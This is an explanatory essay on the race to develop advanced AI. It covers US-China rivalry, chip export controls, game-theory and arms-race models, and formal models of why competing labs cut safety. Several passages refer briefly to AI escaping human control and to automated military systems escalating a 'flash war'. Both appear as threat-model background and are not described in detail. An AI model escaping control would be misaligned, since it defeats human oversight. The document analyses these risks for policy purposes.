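# How competition among states, companies and researchers reinforces the race to develop AI

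## What an AI race is and who is in it

The AI race is the contest among governments, companies and researchers to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, or at least to keep up with whoever does. Its best-known participants are the United States, China and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Writers use the term loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of it, and its editors cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

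In a narrower and more useful sense, a race is a contest in which each party moves faster than it otherwise would because it expects its rivals to move fast. Ordinary competition does not always work this way. A drug company that expects a medicine to sell will develop it whether or not anyone else is working on the same disease. A good deal of AI development is similar. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and revenue of that size would attract investment even if one company had the field to itself.

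A party is in a race if it would slow down once it knew that its rivals would. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers who would never slow down alone all drop in behind the safety car and nobody may overtake. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined it. He answered, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he wished for more time, and the moderator remarked that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace. He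 added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work it out.

By their own account, both men are racing. But such statements are easy to make. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points out that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

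Some writers define a race more strictly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race needs a definite end point (there is no GDP race, they observe). For them, that point is AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. The most likely candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. They doubted in 2025 that a race had begun, since governments were investing little and researchers still moved freely between labs and countries. An article in Lawfare predicts no finish line at all, and only minimal rewards for leading, because rivals can copy digital technology so easily. Both may be right about what the winner will get, but a contest without a finish line can still speed everyone up if enough of them believe it has one. The US Treasury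 Secretary, Scott Bessent, appears to believe this one does. He said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because the Chinese won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

### States, developers and researchers

States compete for military and economic power, and to protect themselves from a rival that might get it first. The Chinese government declared in 2017 that the country would be a "principal world leader" in AI innovation by 2030, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the Associated Press. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. American companies lead, but Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

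Frontier developers, also called labs, are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, investment, computing power and staff, and to be first to AGI or to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. As of December 2026 the front-runners are Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh estimates that each is worth about $1.2 trillion and calls the frontier a two-horse race. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) placed Google DeepMind alongside them. Google DeepMind's parent company can pay for research out of its other business. The other American developers are Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert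 and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

Individual researchers compete for discoveries, pay and influence over how the technology turns out. They move between companies and start new ones. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and in January 2026 Transformer reported that Humans&, a lab founded by former Anthropic, Google and xAI researchers, had raised $480 million. Researchers also copy one another's methods, though less openly than they once did. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis says labs now keep some ideas to themselves because of commercial pressure. Many researchers dislike the pace they help to set, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees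 of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international means of slowing it.

Pressure passes between these levels. Amodei runs a company, and the reason he gave for not slowing down was a rival state.

### Feedback loops and gain

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. It is self-reinforcing when the returning effect pushes in the original direction. In a crowded restaurant, for example, guests raise their voices to be heard over the noise, which adds to the noise, so everyone has to speak up again. *Restaurant acoustics* (Rindel, 2019) compared a simple model of this with measurements from a canteen and two large food courts. The model fitted only if each speaker's voice rose by about half a decibel for every extra decibel of noise. *Lombard effect, intelligibility, ambient noise, and willingness to spend time and money* (Bottalico, Piper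 and Legner, 2022) found nearly the same figure, 0.51, when older adults in a laboratory heard recorded restaurant noise above roughly 58 decibels. In quieter conditions, the response was only about half as strong.

The gain is how much one party's effort rises in response to a unit increase in another's. Suppose the number of guests doubles. If nobody changed their voice, the noise would rise by 3 decibels. But the guests raise their voices by 1.5 decibels in response, then by another 0.75 in response to that, and so on. The series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to 6, which is the rise that Rindel's formula gives for each doubling of the number of guests. In general, when the gain around the loop, *g*, is below 1, an initial increase of *x* grows until it settles at *x*/(1 − *g*). The total is twice the initial increase at a gain of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9. At a gain of 1 or more, the noise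 keeps climbing until something outside the loop stops it, such as the limits of the human voice.

Nobody hears any better, because everyone has raised their voice by about the same amount and the ratio of speech to background noise hasn't changed.

The arithmetic for two rival developers is similar, except that the loop now has two links and their gains multiply. If, for illustration, each lab answers one unit of the other's extra effort with 0.8 units of its own, the gain for the round trip is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and one extra unit of effort at the first lab grows to 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 units. If the second lab's response falls by half, to 0.4, that total drops to about 1.5 units, even though the first lab responds as strongly as before.

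### Two games with different answers

Gain describes how strongly parties respond to one another. Whether they could agree to stop depends on what each stands to win or lose. To analyze this, writers on AI borrow two models from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. In both models, parties A and B each choose to slow down or to race. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

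The prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the case for racing before they attack it, looks like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Any payoffs in the same order give the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks them from highest to lowest as the temptation to defect alone, the reward for joint restraint, the punishment for joint defection, and the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone. Better information does not help when the payoffs are in this order, because A still does best by racing even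 if it is certain that B will slow down.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, since it could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. Their payoffs are:

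| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A should still race, because 1 is better than 0. If B slows, A now does best by slowing too, because 10 is better than 2. The game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one the parties reach depends on what they believe about each other. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* exceeds 1/9. The threshold is this low because the payoff for joint restraint is 10, which reflects the authors' view that racing is extremely dangerous. If that payoff were 3, *p* would have to exceed 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A at any value of *p*.

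The two games therefore call for different remedies. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each side to be able to check on the other, and Katzke and Futerman think the checks could be far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking alone achieves nothing. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing or repeated dealings in which each side can punish the other for its last move.

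Which game theory model fits AI developers and governments depends on whether each does better by racing alone than by joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AGI race could dominate the losers, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with the payoffs tied, racing still never does worse than slowing down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such a case as a weak prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is clearly the best response to restraint only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3.

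The same two rivals can also move from one game to another as their beliefs change. Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause or race toward superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched and judge the harm from losing control to be far smaller than the benefit of winning, a race is the only stable outcome. If they come to see the harm as greater, they can enter a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If they judge the harm to be great enough, both pause out of self-interest. Under some conditions, the leader would pause but the laggard would race to catch up.

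Journalists, including those at Axios and Transformer, usually call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but executives' statements don't establish whether it is that or an assurance game. Hassabis said yes to a pause that every company and country joined, which is sensible in either game because everyone does better by pausing together than by racing together. It would be more informative to ask whether he would hold back if his rivals had already stopped and could not respond if he continued. He would in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma he would accept only a slowdown that bound him along with everyone else.

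The payoffs in both tables are also fixed, but in practice each party's effort changes what the others fear and what they think they can win. A government's alarm can give a company a reason to hurry, and the company's progress can then alarm another government. Which of these links reinforce the race, and which can anyone weaken?

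## How fear of falling behind drives rival states

Two governments can end up racing even if neither plans to attack the other. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis published a classic account of it in 1978. One state takes steps to protect itself. Its rival can't tell whether those steps are for defense or attack, so it assumes the worst and builds up in turn. The first state then takes that build-up as proof that it was right to worry. Sarah Kreps applies this argument to AI in a collection by her and her colleagues, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks AI makes the dilemma worse, because states can hardly see what their rivals have built.

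Intentions are hard to read in any rivalry. American and Chinese officials can't know what the other country's government would do with a large lead in AI, and neither government can bind its successors.

AI capabilities are harder to observe than older weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but progress in AI depends on datasets, private code and computing clusters. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in the same collection that the largest clusters are conspicuous and use a lot of power, so states can make informed estimates of each other's computing power. But the same chips can do many different things, a country can rent them abroad, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A government may know roughly how much computing power its rival has without knowing what the rival has achieved with it. Even with missiles, American leaders in the late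 1950s feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

AI has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that these uses overlap so much that inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. A government whose program is peaceful therefore has no easy way to prove it without revealing those secrets.

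States that distrust each other start to rush when their leaders believe that the first to reach very powerful AI could dominate the rest. A country can tolerate having slightly fewer tanks than its neighbor, but if the next step in AI might be decisive, its leaders see a small gap as the start of a permanent one and waiting as dangerous. Karl Mueller adds in his chapter that the belief need not be true to have this effect, since leaders act on what they expect the technology to do.

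### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, put this kind of spiral into two equations. Let *x* be the size of state A's build-up and *y* the size of state B's. They change over time *t* as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *r*

d*y*/d*t* = *mx* − *by* + *s*

The numbers *k* and *m* measure how strongly each state reacts to what the other already has, while *a* and *b* measure how much each state is slowed by its own costs, which grow with its build-up. The fixed terms *r* and *s* represent the grievance or ambition that would make a state build even if its rival had nothing.

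The build-ups level off if *ab* is greater than *km*, that is, if the costs outweigh the reactions. When A has stopped changing, *x* = (*k*/*a*)*y* + *r*/*a*, so each extra unit on B's side adds *k*/*a* units on A's. Likewise, each extra unit on A's side adds *m*/*b* units on B's. The gain around the loop is the product of the two, *km*/(*ab*), and it must be below 1, as in the restaurant.

Suppose both states start from zero, *a* and *b* are 1, and *r* and *s* are 10. The table gives the size of each state's build-up when both react with a strength of 0.75 and when both react with a strength of 1.5.

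| Years | *k* = *m* = 0.75 | *k* = *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 127.8 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 2,948 |

Both states level off at 40 with the weaker reaction, but they never level off with the stronger one. The two cases look fairly similar after a year, which is a reason not to read too much into the early stages of any real build-up.

Misjudgment can turn a stable rivalry into one that escalates without limit. If each state assumed that its rival had twice as much as it really had, a reaction strength of 0.75 would have the same effect as 1.5. But one state that reacts weakly can be enough to prevent this escalation. If A reacts with a strength of 1.5 and B with only 0.5, the loop gain is 0.75 and the race stops, though only at the high levels of 100 for A and 60 for B.

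Strong reactions can also drive reductions. If goodwill replaces the grievance of 10 in the runaway case, so that *r* and *s* are −10, the states still race when both start above 20. But if both start below 20, each reduction encourages another until both reach zero.

Unlike a battleship, an AI model can earn money, which weakens the drag that *a* and *b* represent. The fixed terms are probably large, since much AI development would go ahead without a rival. Enormous spending on AI is therefore poor evidence of a race between states. A change in one country's effort that followed a change in the other's would be better evidence. The equations also leave out bargaining and foresight, and Richardson said they described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

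### Chips

The US government has tried to slow China's AI development as well as outpace it. Its main tool for slowing China is export controls on the advanced chips used to train AI models, many of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. In Richardson's terms, these controls raise the cost of China's build-up and may also add to its grievance.

The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later it broadened the rules to close loopholes, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that introduced worldwide licensing requirements and covered the weights, or trained parameters, of closed AI models. The Trump administration announced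 in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. The same day, it warned that using certain chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could violate American export controls, as *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* reports.

That autumn the two governments came close to the exchange of blows that Richardson had in mind. On September 29 the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. On October 9 China announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need. Each side had shown that it could hurt the other. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then met in South Korea and agreed to suspend both measures for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025).

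In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales and had them review each case instead. China can receive at most half as many chips as American customers do. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

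By then the Chinese government had begun steering its companies toward domestic chips (ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. In July 2026 Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases of the H200. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while China kept working toward self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company was allowed up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, although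 Chinese technology firms wanted the chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the US government was closing other routes. Guidance from May 31 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips even at sites abroad (Tolomia, 2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access, by which a Chinese company can rent American chips without importing them. Overseas data centers that serve customers in China must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licenses, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That same month, Chinese officials were keeping out chips that the Americans were willing to sell.

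China already wanted its own chip industry before the controls and had made it part of its "Made in China 2025" plan a decade earlier. But the controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market, and when the US government relented, China did not simply go back to buying American chips. The controls may therefore hold China back less over time, while the resentment and the new industry remain. Neither government responds automatically, however. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

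### The argument that America cannot pause

American officials have said plainly that they fear falling behind. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk that AI poses to the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He said on September 8, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, that the United States cannot pause because China won't, Axios reported. If China won, he added, "there is no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). A few days later, Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins."

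Bessent's argument depends on his prediction that China would carry on if the United States stopped, and on his judgment that falling behind would be a disaster. If he is right about both, the United States should keep racing whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. But the prediction remains untested as long as the United States does not offer to pause. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and each official's refusal to pause would then confirm the other's prediction.

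The prediction that China would develop AI at the same speed whatever the United States did is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two countries are locked in a spiral. If the prediction is right, *m* in Richardson's equations is close to zero, so American speed does little to provoke China and there is hardly any feedback loop between them. If fear of the United States does drive Chinese effort, there is a loop, but then an American slowdown should have some effect on China.

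Bessent sees some room for cooperation within the rivalry. In a speech on November 10, he described a new dialogue in which the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed on the warning system at the White House in September, although Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Neither measure would slow the race, but they could reduce the chance that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack.

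### Whether China is racing for the same thing

Bessent's argument depends on China trying to reach the most powerful AI first, but much of Chinese policy has other goals. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in industry, science, health care and government. It sets targets for the use of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A country can meet these adoption targets with good, cheap models, even if they aren't the best in the world.

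The chips in Hong Kong are even stronger evidence because the two goals conflicted there. Beijing put independence from American suppliers first and did not let its companies have the 600,000 powerful chips they were asking for. A government that wanted above all else to reach AGI first would have let them have the chips. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes how China has also spent the year betting on open-source models. If Chinese leaders thought the next model would let its owner dominate the world, they would be unlikely to let companies give it away to anyone, including Americans.

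Chinese officials may instead be restricting chip imports because they expect the United States to cut off supply again and want an industry that can compete at the frontier for decades. They may allow open models only because they do not think today's models are decisive. Beijing did let in some H200s to help with training, which frontier development depends on.

Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than a policy of adoption alone would require. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the 2026 Stanford AI Index puts the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. It also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who found that recent open-weight releases from Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to the American frontier. The analysts thought China was competing mainly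 on cost, openness and distribution. Some Chinese companies do aim beyond adoption, including Alibaba, which has a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek, whose founder has said that AGI is its goal. Benchmark scores can't show whether a company is trying to overtake or only to follow closely, since its scores would be much the same either way.

The evidence fits the view that the Chinese government cares most about adoption and self-sufficiency, while Chinese companies pursue more ambitious goals with its support or at least its permission. This weakens the claim that both states are racing toward the same goal, but it does not show that China would agree to a pause. A country that is behind may see a pause as its chance to catch up, as the laggard does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. And American officials react to what Chinese models can do, whatever the Chinese government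 wants them for.

### Safety or containment

Chinese state media describe American talk of slowing down as part of the race. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against Chinese labs' alleged distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Global Times responded by citing experts who saw no real disagreement between Amodei and the American officials who oppose a slowdown, and who said both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

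In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took a similar line, responding to the debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

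A state newspaper chooses its experts, and they have no special knowledge of what American executives privately want. But parts of the charge are easy to check. According to Chen, who cites Reuters, Amodei did say that democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could while keeping their companies' lead over China. Someone who fears both dangerous AI and Chinese power could propose this, but so could someone who only wants to stay ahead, and Chinese officials would find it hard to tell which motive was behind it. Jervis described the same problem with weapons. Chinese officials would find a proposal more credible if it also limited the American lead, but it would be much harder to win support for it in Washington.

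### Instability

Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about how dangerous the rivalry itself is. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer if it happens openly enough for governments to follow one another's progress. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

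Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry skimp on safety and security, and their governments get less time to understand what is happening. He describes a "flash war," in which automated military systems react to one another and escalate before any human can intervene. He also fears a preemptive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival's AI to neutralize its own nuclear weapons soon. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out how to live with each other's arsenals, but he expects AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

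The two also expected AI to advance at different speeds. Writing in 2025, Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. His forecast has held up better so far, since by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. Kreps's remedy requires both faster progress, which has come, and openness. She concedes that a state may lose by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own. If racing makes states more secretive, it removes the openness that she thinks makes racing safe.

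James Fearon doubts that falling behind would be as disastrous as Bessent fears. He argues that even a country with far better AI could not count on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or on stopping every missile fired in return. The attacker could never test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off any network. The loser of the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

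If Fearon is right, a state that trails in AI has less to fear than its leaders may think. But Mueller's point about belief applies here, because a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still attack to prevent that loss. He suggests three ways to discourage such an attack: protecting or hiding AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance, such as by sharing information or technology. It is difficult to retaliate against a cyberattack or an act of sabotage that nobody can trace. Hiding facilities also makes it harder for a rival to know what is in them, and Kreps thinks this is the uncertainty most likely to cause a war.

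The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. The cartel would have to include companies because they, not governments, build the most capable systems. Brundage finds that these companies are already cutting corners.

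## Models of why competing developers cut safety

A company developing AI has a selfish reason to be careful, because its own staff and investors will suffer along with the public if its AI escapes human control. Several formal models try to explain why that reason may not be enough to stop it from cutting corners on safety. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

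### How a lead buys safety

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

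In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins would put *e* close to 1. Amodei's comment at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out suggests that enmity between the two of them is much lower.

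Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader has chosen safety *s*, the second team has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team then gets 1 − *e*. Or it can overtake the leader by being less careful. To make up for its lower capability, it must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and gets a working AI with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much. The second team holds back only if

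*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety of up to 0.5 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.4. Winning would be worth just under 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If enmity rises to 1 and the teams' capabilities stay the same, the second team has more to lose by coming second, so the leader can choose a safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

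When two teams are level, their lead is 0, so the formula puts their safety at 0 too, even if they dislike each other only slightly. Each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until no precautions are left. Real developers would probably stop sooner. The result depends on the rule that the smallest advantage decides the race.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

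To see how the danger varies, Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. They then vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
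| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. With two teams and a *μ* of 2, the risk isn't worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, since it will rarely win by being careful. Two teams that know their capabilities are close also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

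More information can make the race safer when enmity is low and cutting corners counts for more than skill. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if both teams know everything and 78 percent if each knows only its own capability.

These results bear on Kreps's hope that the race will be safer if governments can follow one another's progress. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that she could be right if luck plays a large enough part in who wins. It studies two states and drops the rule that the higher score always wins, so a higher score only makes winning more likely. Openness then leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. The second effect is stronger only if small leads are very decisive.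 In the case the paper plots, the two effects balance when a lead of 0.1 in the score gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk of an accident at a losing lab makes everyone less careful, because each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now prevent only part of the danger. If both states' precautions count equally, the enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, each may choose only half as much safety as before.

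### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Armstrong and colleagues combine a team's reasons for wanting to win into a single number. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates several of those reasons and calculates how large each would have to be.

The model has three labs and covers a "takeoff period," which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and decides how much to spend on making its models more capable. If one lab causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Going slower makes a catastrophe less likely, because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. Gan assumes, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that racing labs spend half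 their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The last two figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan then asks how much safer one more month would have to make the takeoff before a lab would accept the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the momentary risk added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the delay for a fall in cumulative hazard of just 0.25 percent. That is their monthly discount rate, or what it costs them to wait a month for their money.

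A racing lab will accept the delay only if the hazard falls by far more, about 8.3 percent. Besides the 0.25 percent, the lab loses 2.5 percent because a delay hurts its chances of winning the prize, commercial leadership, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. The danger it creates by hurrying threatens all three labs, but it counts only its own third of the harm, so the hazard must fall by three times 2.75 percent.

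Gan attributes 0.25 points of this to discounting, 0.50 to the shared hazard and 7.5 to the contest for the prize. The 7.5 points already include the multiplication by three. If each lab counted all the harm it caused, the contest would add only 2.5 points. The other 5 come from the combined effect of the contest and the shared hazard.

That is why Gan gets different answers about which matters more. The table shows what happens when either is absent:

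| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Taking away the prize removes 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if this is done first. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, it removes only another 39 percent. The average of these two figures is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

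Gan's figure for the pull of the prize is whatever is needed, on top of discounting and the shared hazard, to make labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan did not measure it in any real market. The model leaves out the money that labs earn along the way and any wish to stay ahead of China. If those motives also make labs hurry, the figure for the prize includes their effect.

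Labs' beliefs about the danger also matter. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to make labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even with no prize. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though the comparable figure should be higher because those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed. Still, a lab leader who thinks the risk is small needs little encouragement from rivals to race.

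Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab has as much to gain from hurrying as before. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers, because better safety makes hurrying less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

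### The number of competitors

A developer's own precautions matter less to it when it has many rivals, because they protect it only if it wins. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A team's precautions therefore protect it half the time when there are two teams and a fifth of the time when there are five, but cutting them improves its chances of winning by the same amount in both cases.

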